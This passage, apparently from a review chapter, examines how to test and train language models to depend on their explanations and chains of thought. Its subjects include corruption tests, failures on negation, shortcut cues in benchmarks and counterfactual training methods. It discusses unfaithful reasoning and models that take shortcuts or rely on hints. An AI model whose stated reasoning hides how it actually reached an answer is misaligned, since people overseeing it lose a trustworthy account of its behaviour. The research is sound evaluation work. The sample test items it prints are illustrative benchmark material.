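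The habit of repeating earlier words makes sense for a program that learned to predict ordinary text. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) counted words in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and found that the more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again.

Niu and colleagues distinguish this from a second kind of copying, in which a model given the start of a familiar sequence continues it as before. Unlike the first kind, this depends on the order of the words as well as the words themselves. CEDAR's corruptions affect the two kinds differently because they move or break up the phrase "I am so happy", which comes right before the reply in inference probing.

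| Explanation | What happens to "I am so happy" |
|---|---|
| Valid | Intact, right before the reply |
| Swapped | Intact, but eight words further back |
| Negated | Intact, right before the reply |
| Incorrect | Intact or missing, depending on the consequent |
| Shuffled | Scattered across the sentence |
| Dropped | Some words may be missing |
| Reversed | Backwards, at the start of the sentence |

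DialoGPT's responses became much less probable after complete corruptions. The drop could be a reaction to bad grammar, but it could equally come from losing a phrase the model would otherwise have repeated. Copying could also help a model reject incorrect explanations. The incorrect explanation "I possess a house enables I live in a house" doesn't contain "happy", so copying gives the valid explanation an advantage even if the model has learned nothing about houses.

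Swapping keeps all the words and both phrases but changes their distance from the reply. A model that copies most readily from the nearest words would favour the valid explanation, and one that avoids repeating the previous sentence would favour the swapped one. Neither preference is related to causes. Of the six corruptions, negation best avoids this problem because it leaves the phrase where it was.

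A simple control is to replace the connective with "and". "I found a buyer for the house and I am so happy" contains the same words to copy, in the same places, without the causal claim. If the reply is just as probable after this sentence as after the one with "causes", the causal claim had no effect. Another option is to write explanations that share no content words with the response, which also solves the problem of asserting B. Tests on chains of thought need a similar precaution when the chain already states the final answer.

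### The word "not"

Negation lowered the attribution scores of DialoGPT and the BART models. Language models may handle "not" poorly in general, so the drop does not by itself show that these models have a poor grasp of reasons.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that Truong and colleagues tested GPT-3 and similar models in 2023 and found them largely insensitive to negation. Larger models were sometimes worse, and only instruction tuning reduced the problem. The paper also cites a 2026 audit of ethical decisions in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77 per cent of the time under simple negation.

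Later models still make such mistakes. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not" or a similar word to questions that models had answered correctly. Asked what is not the capital of Spain, a model may still answer "Madrid". The eight models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 per cent of cases, averaged over the benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40 per cent. People rarely ask such questions outside a test, so these rates probably overstate how often "not" causes errors in ordinary use.

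The models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident of it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to how negation works inside four of the models. Negation weakens the retrieval of the original answer and promotes a favoured alternative, but if the weakening is too slight, the model still gives the original answer. If dialogue models behave similarly, a negated explanation should have the least effect on replies that the history already makes very probable. Scoring replies without an explanation would identify these cases.

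Training can reduce the problem. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B to make larger corrections where it had been more confident. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58 to 97 per cent on the benchmark they trained on and from 47 to 85 per cent on five others. The model lost almost no general ability.

A model can also respond to "not" and still give a wrong answer. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open-weight models 648 pairs of prompts, one with a negation (such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a") and one without. The models scored the correct answer above the wrong one on only 45 to 58 per cent of the prompts with a negation, compared with 92 to 97 per cent of those without. Yet adding the negation raised the correct answer's score relative to the wrong one's in 95 to 98 per cent of pairs, though often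 by too little to change which answer came first.

The shortfall on negated prompts came partly from attention modules in the later layers. These modules, which move information between positions in the text, promoted words that were merely related to the topic, such as "frog" after "amphibian". Restricting them raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on negated prompts from 45 to 66 per cent.

Inference probing resembles measuring the shift, because it compares the same response under two inputs, whereas attribution probing resembles measuring accuracy, because one string has to be more probable than another. This fits DialoGPT's odd results in the first version of the CEDAR paper, where it did well on negated explanations in inference probing but badly in attribution probing. The negation may have moved the model's probabilities in the right direction, but not by enough to outweigh whatever already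 made the negated sentence probable.

A tester can keep the word "not" from determining the result by writing corruptions without it, for example by changing "wanted to sell" to "wanted to keep", or by making "not" equally common in valid and corrupted explanations. The best-known repair of a reasoning test is based on the second method.

### An argument test that models solved without the argument

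Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, built a test around warrants, the unstated assumptions that connect a reason to a claim. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, and the task is to pick the one that makes the reason support the claim. One item looks like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly |
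| Reason | People can choose not to use Google |
| Correct warrant | Other search engines do not redirect to Google |
| Alternative | All other search engines redirect to Google |

The arguments came from readers' comments on *New York Times* debates. For each one, crowd workers invented a warrant that would make the reason support the opposite claim, then changed the warrant as little as possible so that the reason supported the original claim. After further checks, the dataset had 1,970 items, 444 of them for testing. On a sample of 100 test items, 173 people averaged 79.8 per cent correct, and those with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9 per cent.

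In a competition on this task, all but one of the entries scored 60 per cent or less. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) then trained BERT, a transformer that reads a text in both directions at once, on the same task. Its best run out of 20 reached 77 per cent, three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao found this hard to believe, because the items require knowledge that nobody had supplied, such as how a redirect relates to a monopoly.

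The word "not" hinted at the correct answer. It appeared in exactly one of the two warrants in 64 per cent of items, and in those items the warrant with "not" was correct 61 per cent of the time. This may be due to how the workers wrote the warrants, since the easiest small change that reverses a sentence is to insert "not".

This one word can't account for BERT's score. In the test items it pointed to the correct warrant only 52 per cent of the time, so a rule that followed the word where it appeared and guessed elsewhere would score about 51.5 per cent. Niven and Kao describe it as the strongest single-word cue among many. The other cues include common words such as "is" and "are" and pairs such as "will not".

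To measure the combined effect of all the cues, Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone. The best run reached 71 per cent, even though there is no argument to understand without the claim and the reason. Adding the reason raised the best run to 75 per cent, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to 71 and conclude that cues explain the whole 77 per cent. That sum is rough, because it combines the best runs of separate experiments and treats their gains as independent. *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12* (2018), which describes an earlier system of theirs, had already reported that ignoring the claim lowered performance relatively little, which hinted at the problem.

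Niven and Kao's decisive evidence came from a new test set, in which they copied each item, negated the claim and reversed the correct answer. In the copy of the Google item, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant is correct in one version and wrong in the other, so any method that uses only the warrants must choose the same one both times and score exactly 50 per cent.

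BERT's best run on this set scored 53 per cent, and its average was 50. If the trained model had some understanding of arguments as well as using cues, it should still have scored above chance. The result does not show that BERT could not learn the task. It was trained on the original items, where following cues raised its score, so the training did little to encourage a harder method.

The effect of such cues depends heavily on training. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) scored both versions of the test by average log probability, much as CEDAR does, using models that had no training on the task. The larger BERT got 47.7 per cent on the original items and 51.7 on the mirrored version. The best model, RoBERTa-large, got 54.3 and 59.9. Without training on the task, the cues in the original items gave no visible advantage. In CEDAR, the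 risk from such cues is greatest for the BART-base model trained on valid explanations. The other models could rely only on tendencies they already had, such as copying.

*ArgBench*, a collection of 46 argumentation tasks by Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026), still includes the task of choosing between warrants, taken from the 2018 competition. Its main results average this task with four others, and GPT-4.1 had the best average F1 score, 0.56. A high score on the original warrant items alone would still need to be checked against the mirrored ones.

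### Mirroring corrupted explanations

CEDAR's corrupted explanations are always wrong, so anything that marks them as corrupted also gives away the answer. Adding a second response, like the second target in EWoK's items, would give each explanation a reply that it supports. Mirroring the wording as well takes four explanations, here with "I'm so happy" and "Please call it off" as Casey's possible replies to the news of the buyer:

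| Explanation | Response it supports |
|---|---|
| Casey wanted to sell the house | I'm so happy |
| Casey did not want to sell the house | Please call it off |
| Casey wanted to keep the house | Please call it off |
| Casey did not want to keep the house | I'm so happy |

Each response is paired once with an explanation that contains "not" and once with one that doesn't, and the same is true of "sell" and "keep". A rule based on only one of these words is therefore right half the time. Copying words from the explanations helps little, because neither response contains "not" or any content word from them.

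The next table applies the first two explanations to two imaginary models. Model A uses the reason. Model B gives any text a lower probability after a sentence with "not".

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| NLL of "I'm so happy" after "wanted to sell" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| NLL of "I'm so happy" after "did not want to sell" | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| NLL difference | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| NLL of "Please call it off" after "did not want to sell" | 1.5 | 2.3 |
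| NLL of "Please call it off" after "wanted to sell" | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| NLL difference | +0.9 | −0.3 |

With only the first response, as in CEDAR, both models succeed. When the second response is added, model B fails because its two differences cancel out. A stricter test could count an item as correct only if both differences are positive. Guessing would then score 0.25, and a model that always favours the same explanation would score 0.

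Mirroring also removes the main weakness of attribution probing. Write E₁ and E₂ for the two explanations and R₁ and R₂ for the responses they support. Bayes' rule gives

[P(R₁ | H, E₁) × P(R₂ | H, E₂)] / [P(R₁ | H, E₂) × P(R₂ | H, E₁)] = [P(E₁ | H, R₁) × P(E₂ | H, R₂)] / [P(E₂ | H, R₁) × P(E₁ | H, R₂)]

The prior probabilities of the explanations cancel, because each explanation appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. The result therefore no longer depends on how common or grammatical a sentence is, and the tester doesn't need a neutral text for a PMI correction. As before, the equation holds for whole-string probabilities in a perfectly consistent model.

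Tests that swap cause and effect in an explanation need responses that depend on which event caused the other. Suppose someone asks whose fault a ruined evening was. The natural answer is "Ana's" if Sam shouted because Ana left, and "Sam's" if Ana left because Sam shouted. A competent reader would answer differently even though both explanations state the same two facts and contain the same two names.

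In this pair, the right answer is always the person named first, so name order is itself a cue. Rewording half of the items as "Sam shouted because Ana left" removes this cue by putting the right name second in those items.

Checks like this are still necessary after mirroring, which only guarantees that no single part of an item gives away the answer, because a combination of parts still can. When Niven and Kao also trained on items with negated claims, performance rose above chance again, which they attributed to patterns across claims and warrants together. If a test used only the first two explanations of Casey's wishes, a model could succeed by matching a negative sentence with a negative reply. The versions with "keep" block that shortcut. A tester who trains a model on mirrored items would need different wordings in the test set to catch other shortcuts.

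## Training models to depend on the explanation

If damaging a reason barely changes a model's output, a developer can train the model to respond more strongly to the damage. Since 2021, several teams have used the comparison behind corruption tests as a training signal, and their models became more sensitive to damage. Whether the models also became more sensitive to logical validity depends on the kind of damage used in training and on which answer training rewarded when the reason was damaged.

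An early version dealt with dialogue histories. Zhou, Li and Li (2021), in *Learning from Perturbations*, damaged histories in much the same ways as Sankar and colleagues, then rewarded the model for responses that became less likely as a result:

reward = NLL(R | damaged H) − NLL(R | H)

Both terms are summed over the response's tokens rather than averaged. "I don't know" is about equally likely after any history and scores near zero, while a reply that fits only this conversation scores high. After training, damaging the history raised the perplexity of the correct response on DailyDialog by 3.69, compared with 2.71 for the same model without this training. Rewording the history without changing its meaning raised perplexity by 0.77, compared with 0.75. The model became more sensitive to damage but not to wording in general. However, training and test used similar damage, including shuffled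 words, so part of the gain could come from detecting broken English.

### How PINTO works

*PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to explanations. Its system answers multiple-choice questions with two models. The first, GPT-NeoX, has 20 billion parameters and stays frozen, meaning training never changes it. After seeing seven worked examples, it writes a rationale, a short supporting text, for each answer choice, with no information about which choice is correct. For a question about where to put leftover cake, it wrote that refrigerators store food and that ovens bake cakes. Both statements are true, but only the first helps answer the question.

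The second model, T5-base, has 220 million parameters. It reads the question q, the list of choices A and the rationale rᵢ for one choice aᵢ, and scores that choice by the average log probability of its tokens t₁, …, tₙ:

ρᵢ = (1/n) × [log P(t₁ | q, A, rᵢ) + … + log P(tₙ | q, A, rᵢ, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

The score ρᵢ is the NLL with the sign reversed, so PINTO scores an answer given a reason in the same way that inference probing scores a response. Dividing exp(ρᵢ) by the sum of exp(ρ) over all choices gives the probability P(aᵢ | q, A, R), where R is the set of rationales.

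The standard training loss is

L_std = −Σ Q(aᵢ) × log P(aᵢ | q, A, R)

where Q is 1 for the correct choice and 0 for the others. A model can lower this loss without using the rationales if the wording of the question gives the answer away. PINTO therefore adds a second loss, computed on damaged rationales R′. For each batch of training examples, the software picks one of two kinds of damage at random. It either blocks T5's attention to the rationale, so that T5 can't read it at all, or replaces 30 per cent of the rationale's tokens with random ones.

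The target also changes, through a technique called label smoothing:

Q′(aᵢ) = (1 − ε) × Q(aᵢ) + ε × U(aᵢ)

L_c-reg = −Σ Q′(aᵢ) × log P(aᵢ | q, A, R′)

U gives every choice the same probability, and ε, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the target moves towards U. Training minimises the sum of the two losses. Wang and colleagues call the second loss counterfactual regularisation.

Suppose there are five choices and ε is 0.2. The smoothed target is then 0.8 + 0.04 = 0.84 for the correct choice and 0.04 for each of the others. The table gives both losses for three invented sets of probabilities.

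| Probability of the correct choice | Probability of each other choice | L_std, if the rationale is intact | L_c-reg, if the rationale is damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

More confidence in the correct choice always lowers the loss when the rationale is intact. If the rationale is damaged, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.84, so training pushes the model to be less sure than it would be with an intact one.

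The correct choice still has the highest probability, at 0.84, and would for any ε below 1, so PINTO never trains the model to change its answer when the rationale is bad. Both kinds of damage also resemble complete corruption, since random tokens break the grammar and blocked attention removes the rationale. A model could do well on the second loss by detecting random words or a missing rationale and lowering its confidence, without learning which reasons support which answers. The standard loss gives some incentive to learn that, because many wrong choices come with weak rationales, but a model trained without the second loss has the same incentive.

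### What PINTO gained

The faithfulness score in the next table measures, in percentage points, how much the rationale helps a separate model predict T5's answers. "Standard training" means training the same two models without the second loss.

| | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no rationales | 58.7 | 58.1 | 55.9 | 35.6 |
| Accuracy, standard training | 59.5 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 37.5 |
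| Accuracy, PINTO | 61.7 | 60.9 | 58.9 | 37.8 |
| Faithfulness, standard training | 18.8 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 37.9 |
| Faithfulness, PINTO | 24.2 | 3.4 | 18.0 | 39.0 |

PINTO improved on standard training in every column, though its accuracy gain on QASC was much smaller than the variation between runs. It also had the best accuracy in all five tests where T5 was trained on one question set and tested on another.

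The largest gain in faithfulness was on CommonsenseQA, and it came from the random tokens. The score was 22.5 with random tokens alone and 17.4 with blocked attention alone, which is lower than after standard training. The gain disappeared when RoBERTa-large, a stronger model, replaced T5. Its faithfulness score was 29.5 after standard training and 29.4 with PINTO.

In a test with fluent text, Wang and colleagues had GPT-NeoX write rationales for the original answer choices but a different, randomly chosen question. These rationales lowered PINTO's accuracy by 2.62 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.55 on OpenBookQA, compared with 0.88 and 0.35 after standard training. Some of the sensitivity to gibberish therefore carried over to ordinary sentences. But a drop of 2.62 points from 61.7 means the model did almost as well with reasons meant for another question. Some of those rationales may still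 have been useful, since a statement that refrigerators store food helps with many questions. The test also measures sensitivity to relevance, so it can't show whether the model distinguishes a valid argument from an invalid one on the same subject.

### CEDAR's retest of a model that states its knowledge

*Think Before You Speak* used CEDAR to test a dialogue model trained to use background knowledge without any corrupted examples. The model was DialoGPT, further trained on dialogues with ConceptNet facts inserted before some replies, such as "rose is a type of flower" before a suggestion to buy red roses. It learned to write the fact before the reply. Human judges found that about 77 per cent of its replies used the knowledge it had written. Its replies got worse when it was given facts from another dialogue.

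These are the inference probing results, with the NLL difference in brackets after each accuracy:

| Collection | Logical: DialoGPT | Logical: new model | Complete: DialoGPT | Complete: new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 0.57 (−0.01) | 0.61 (+0.15) | 0.71 (+0.15) | 0.88 (+1.38) |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 0.60 (+0.03) | 0.57 (+0.07) | 0.77 (+0.25) | 0.86 (+1.24) |
| MuTual | 0.62 (+0.03) | 0.57 (+0.07) | 0.79 (+0.22) | 0.87 (+1.14) |
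| SocialIQA | 0.64 (+0.03) | 0.56 (+0.05) | 0.87 (+0.40) | 0.89 (+1.47) |

Scrambling an explanation now had a large effect. The average difference of 1.31 makes a ten-token response nearly half a million times as probable after the intact explanation as after the scrambled one. On logical corruptions, the new model's accuracy stayed between 0.56 and 0.61, and plain DialoGPT did better on three of the four collections. The new model had learned to use the sentence before its reply, and a scrambled sentence looked unlike any fact from its training, so it could respond to scrambling without being able to tell a good reason from a bad one.

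The comparison with plain DialoGPT may be slightly unfair because the new model also trained on dialogues from these four collections. Compared with CEDAR's own fine-tuned DialoGPT, the new model scored 14 points higher on logical corruptions and 17 points higher on complete ones. Its score on logical corruptions was still only eight points above chance. Without separate scores for swapped, negated and incorrect explanations, readers can't tell which of these account for the improvement.

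The retest also lists KS-RoBERTa, a model that uses facts a separate program selects from ConceptNet. All 16 of its figures match those Zhou and colleagues reported for GPT-2 trained on TopicalChat. Two different models are unlikely to match on every figure, and the row is probably the GPT-2 result mislabeled, so it adds no evidence about models that use selected facts.

### Fluent reasons for wrong answers

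Later methods replaced gibberish with readable arguments for the wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, had GPT-NeoX write a rationale r′ as if a wrong answer a′ were correct. A student model with 3 billion parameters then learned to give that wrong answer after reading the rationale, with the loss

L = −log P(a′ | q, r′)

Ordinary examples taught the student model to give the correct answer after a rationale that supported it. Because the same question had different answers depending on the rationale, the student could no longer rely on the question alone.

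However, the student could learn to answer yes-or-no questions in the counterfactual examples without reading the rationale. Every training input began with a keyword that marked it as factual or counterfactual. Because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, the student could reverse its usual answer whenever it saw the counterfactual keyword. This shortcut doesn't work for questions with five choices, because the keyword doesn't reveal which wrong answer to give.

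Human judges found that 48 per cent of a sample of rationales for StrategyQA supported the given answer when the rationales were generated with ordinary decoding. A decoding method that favoured words specific to the answer raised this to only 63 per cent.

SCOTT's students became more sensitive to their rationales. But although training used fluent reasoning, the test replaced half of the tokens at random, which is complete corruption again. The result therefore leaves open whether the students became more sensitive to logic.

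Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, used fluent text for both. Their method, FRODO, trains one model to write chains of thought and another to answer from them. The answering model has three losses, where x is the question, r_w and r_l are a correct and a counterfactual chain, and y_w and y_l are the answers they lead to:

| Loss | Purpose |
|---|---|
| −log P(y_w given x, r_w) | Give the correct answer after the correct chain |
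| −log P(y_l given x, r_l) | Give the other answer after the counterfactual chain |
| max(0, 1 − [h(x, r_w, y_w) − h(x, r_l, y_w)]) | Score the correct answer higher after the correct chain than after the other |

Here h is the model's raw score for an answer. The paper prints the third loss with the opposite sign, which would shrink the gap that Paul and colleagues want to widen.

To test the result, the researchers had GPT-4 alter a question and write a chain of thought for the altered version. For example, one question asks whether Poseidon is similar to Vulcan, and its altered version asks about Neptune, who is a sea god like Poseidon. They then gave the model the original question with the chain about Neptune and measured the fall in accuracy. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell by 32.2 points after ordinary training on chains of thought and by 39.9 with FRODO. On QuaRel, a set of questions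 about how physical quantities affect each other, it fell by 29.2 and 31.2 points, respectively.

FRODO therefore increased sensitivity to the claims in a fluent chain. But the chain about Neptune is a sound argument about a different god. Someone judging its logic would ignore it as irrelevant to Vulcan, and this measure would count that as a failure. GPT-4 was penalised in this way on school maths problems. Paul and colleagues observed that it treated the altered steps as mistakes and went on to reason correctly, which lowered its score to 21.0, compared with 56.3 for ChatGPT.

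The model that writes FRODO's chains learns more directly to tell good reasoning from bad, because it is trained to prefer correct chains to counterfactual and irrelevant ones. In a manual check of 100 chains, the share of relevant ones rose after this training from 74 to 77 per cent on QuaRel and from 54 to 59 per cent on OpenBookQA, but the sample is too small for either rise to be good evidence of an improvement. About 40 per cent of the remaining errors were invalid steps.

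### Changing a single operator

The training closest to CEDAR's logical corruptions comes from Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*. They make a small edit to the model's own chain T, such as changing a plus to a minus, to get a broken chain T′. A checking program confirms that the original is valid and the edited version isn't. Training then minimises

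L = −log P(correct answer | X, T) − λ × D(P(Y | X, T), P(Y | X, T′))

where X is the question, Y is the answer and λ is a weight, 0.5 by default. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Because of the minus sign before λ, training pushes the answers after the two chains apart.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, edits to the reasoning changed 22.4 per cent of Llama-2-13B's correct answers after ordinary fine-tuning and 85.1 per cent after this training. Accuracy fell from 81.3 to 80.5 per cent. The share of answers changed rose by a similar amount on logic puzzles but by less on tasks with less formal reasoning, such as questions that require searching for documents, where it rose by 16.6 points.

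Two controls suggest that the model had not simply become more likely to change its answer after any edit. Its answers stayed the same after paraphrasing more often than before, by 16 to 20 points, and kinds of edit that were absent from its training still changed 64 to 76 per cent of its answers. Among these methods, this one provides the best evidence that training can increase sensitivity to a logical detail in fluent text. One reason for caution is that the baseline of 81.3 per cent is surprisingly high for Llama-2-13B, a model from 2023.

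Akter and colleagues give an example in which the correct step is 20 − 8 = 12 and the edited chain reads 20 + 8 = 12. The ordinary model still answers 12, and the newly trained one answers 28. It can't have copied 28 from the chain, so it responded to the plus sign. Yet 28 is the wrong answer to the question. There are at least three ways to handle such an edit:

| What the model does | Answer | Counts as sensitive |
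|---|---|---|
| Ignores the chain | 12 | No |
| Detects that the plus sign conflicts with the question and corrects it | 12 | No |
| Follows the plus sign | 28 | Yes |

The training penalises the careful model in the second row as much as the careless one in the first. It teaches a model to depend on its reasoning chain, which helps people trace where an answer came from, but it doesn't teach the model to reject a bad step.

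Other recent methods have the same aim. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) trains models to prefer answers that follow an edited intermediate step over "stubborn" ones that stick to the original question. *LIFT* (2025) selects steps for training by replacing each with an irrelevant fact and checking whether the answer changes, so it rewards relevance more than validity.

Rewarding good reasoning directly has pitfalls too. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) rewarded vision-language models only when the answer was correct and the reasoning was consistent with it. This helped keep reasoning and answers consistent, but training could collapse onto shortcuts, in which case the models failed to learn to tell valid reasoning from invalid. *FaithRL* (2026) rewards reasoning steps that the evidence supports. It raised the proportion of such steps by 31.1 per cent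 on the kinds of question used in training, but by only 6.5 per cent on others.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, vary the question and leave the reasoning intact. They reward a model for chains of thought that let a second model predict the first model's answers to altered questions, such as questions with a hint that favours one option. This raised the accuracy of detecting when a model relied on such a hint by 35 points. The improvement did not extend to hints that steer a model away from an option.

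*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trains with one measure of faithfulness and tests with others, which is a fairer check on any of these methods. To measure sensitivity to logic, the test would also need broken chains that a careful model should reject. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by following every edit.

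## Corrupting step-by-step reasoning

Many current models write out their reasons in a chain of thought before answering, and researchers have applied corruption tests to these chains. CEDAR's explanation is a single sentence, but a chain has several steps, so the tester has to choose which step to corrupt and whether to keep the later ones. The chain also often ends by stating the answer. Most of these tests measure whether the final answer is correct, or whether it changes, instead of the probability of a fixed response. Accuracy is easier to understand than an NLL difference, but it misses effects too small to change the answer.

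Some researchers damage the solved examples in a prompt, which show the model what to do, while others damage the reasoning that leads to the answer they are testing.

### Invalid reasoning in worked examples

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote worked examples so that the reasoning no longer supported the answer. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid reasoning adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version starts with the difference between the sisters' amounts, 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the same correct answer, 39.

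They put these examples in front of 800 new problems from GSM8K and gave them to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 15.4% |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5% |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5% |
| Valid reasoning with its parts in the wrong order | 23.1% |
| Reasoning about a different subject | 11.0% |

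The invalid examples gave about 73 per cent of the improvement that the valid ones gave. Making the reasoning invalid did some harm, since the model solved 134 problems only with the valid examples and 62 only with the invalid ones. Putting the steps in the wrong order did much more harm, and reasoning about a different subject was worse than no reasoning.

Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, repeated the experiment on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks on which earlier models had done worse than the average person. They wrote three worked examples for each task and tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, on 200 to 250 questions per task. One invalid example drops a "not" from a logical expression on the grounds that English doesn't allow double negatives. Averaged over the tasks, Codex did nearly as well when the examples contained invalid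 reasoning as when they contained valid reasoning, and better than when they gave only answers.

While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the published examples for at least three tasks already contained errors. One example changed −41 to −61 partway through a multiplication by −3 but still gave 123, the correct product for −41.

These experiments don't show whether a model uses the reason for the answer at hand, because the invalid reasoning belongs to other questions and the model writes a new chain for each new question. Wang and colleagues read these new chains and found that the reasoning was valid in almost all cases where the final answer was correct. In the house dialogue, this would be like showing a model a bad explanation of someone else's reply and then letting it write its own explanation of Casey's.

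The experiments test how much a model learns from examples. Wang and colleagues concluded that InstructGPT had acquired most of its reasoning ability in training, and that the examples mainly showed it what form the output should take. A model that had learned the logic of the invalid examples would have done worse on the new problems.

Models can make some use of invalid reasoning if the prompt labels it. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Chia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used worked examples that each had a correct explanation and a copy marked as wrong, in which software had shuffled the numbers or names. This raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo on GSM8K from 69.2 to 79.0 per cent. In a preliminary test, wrong explanations with hand-written logical errors raised accuracy to 76.0 per cent, slightly less than explanations that were out of order or about something else.

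### Mistakes in the chain behind the answer

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, inserted mistakes into a model's own reasoning to test whether that reasoning was faithful, meaning that it accurately represented how the model reached its answer. A 175-billion-parameter assistant model first answered multiple-choice questions from eight tests, usually after writing three to six sentences of reasoning. An earlier version of the model, without the assistant training, then rewrote one sentence of that reasoning to include a mistake. The researchers deleted everything after the mistake, let the assistant model continue from there, and asked for its answer again.

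In one question, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four. The original chain multiplied the two figures and got 7.2 per cent. In the damaged chain, 24 per cent became 20 per cent. The model continued with the false figure, got 6 per cent, found that this was not among the options and chose 4.67 per cent.

The test counted this as a changed answer, but it would not have if the model had chosen the option closest to 6. That option was 7.2, the original answer, which was slightly closer than 4.67. Multiple-choice questions can therefore hide the effect of a corrupted step, because a model can follow the mistake and still choose the same option.

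Lanham and colleagues summarised each test with a score that averages over the position of the mistake. It is 0 if the mistakes never change the answer and 1 if they always do. The table shows four of the eight tests:

| Test | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | Effect of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 42% | 43% | 0.31 |
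| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71% | 66% | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science questions) | 96% | 96% | 0.07 |

The model could answer nearly all the ARC Easy questions without a chain, so mistakes in the chain could do little harm. The scores also include some changes that the mistakes didn't cause, because the model wrote the rest of each chain afresh, with some randomness, and might sometimes have reached a different answer even with the original sentence left in place.

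In another experiment, Lanham and colleagues replaced the whole chain with rows of dots. Accuracy was no better than without a chain, so the extra length alone didn't help. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a simple form of this test and counts a chain as unfaithful if replacing it with a single "..." leaves the answer unchanged. Like other complete corruptions, this can show that the model needed something in the chain, but not that it needed the logic.

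### Ignoring, correcting and carrying forward

Suppose a model must work out how much money three people have altogether. Jethro has $20, Patricia has $60, and Carmen needs $7 more to have twice as much as Jethro. Carmen therefore has 40 − 7 = 33 dollars, but a tester changes this step to 40 − 7 = 89. As with the minus sign that Akter and colleagues changed to a plus, the model can ignore the error, correct it or carry it forward. Ignoring or correcting it gives the right total, $113, while carrying it forward gives $169.

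When a model gives the correct answer despite a corrupted step, accuracy alone can't show whether it ignored the error or corrected it. If it ignored the error, the step probably had no influence on the answer, whereas a model that corrected the error must have detected that something was wrong with the step.

The problem comes from *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026), in which models were given the beginning of a solution and had to complete it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash called the 89 a typo and replaced it with 33. Mistral Large first proposed to review the solution and correct any mistakes, then worked out 33 without mentioning the 89. Mistral's response is hard to classify even with the full text available. On another problem, GPT-4o-mini read that 42 + 14 = 54 and carried the error forward, halving 54 to get 27 instead of the correct 28.

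Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, counted the three reactions in thousands of chains. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step, deleted the later steps and had the model continue. They changed a number or an operation on GSM8K, and added faulty arguments, such as a misleading analogy or a confident claim that a wrong option was correct, on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Another language model then classified each continuation.

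| Test | Gemma-2-9B ignored | Gemma-2-9B corrected | Gemma-2-9B carried forward | Llama-3.1-8B carried forward | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Whether a continuation is classified as ignoring the error or correcting it depends heavily on the instructions given to the judging model. When Jia and Mu tried four sets of instructions on the 15,336 Gemma continuations that had not carried the error forward, the share classified as ignoring it ranged from 4.0 to 89.2 per cent. Two people also classified 500 continuations. They usually agreed with each other, but their verdict matched the published label in only 76 per cent of cases, mostly because they saw no correction where the judging model had reported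 one. The correction rates in the table are therefore probably too high.

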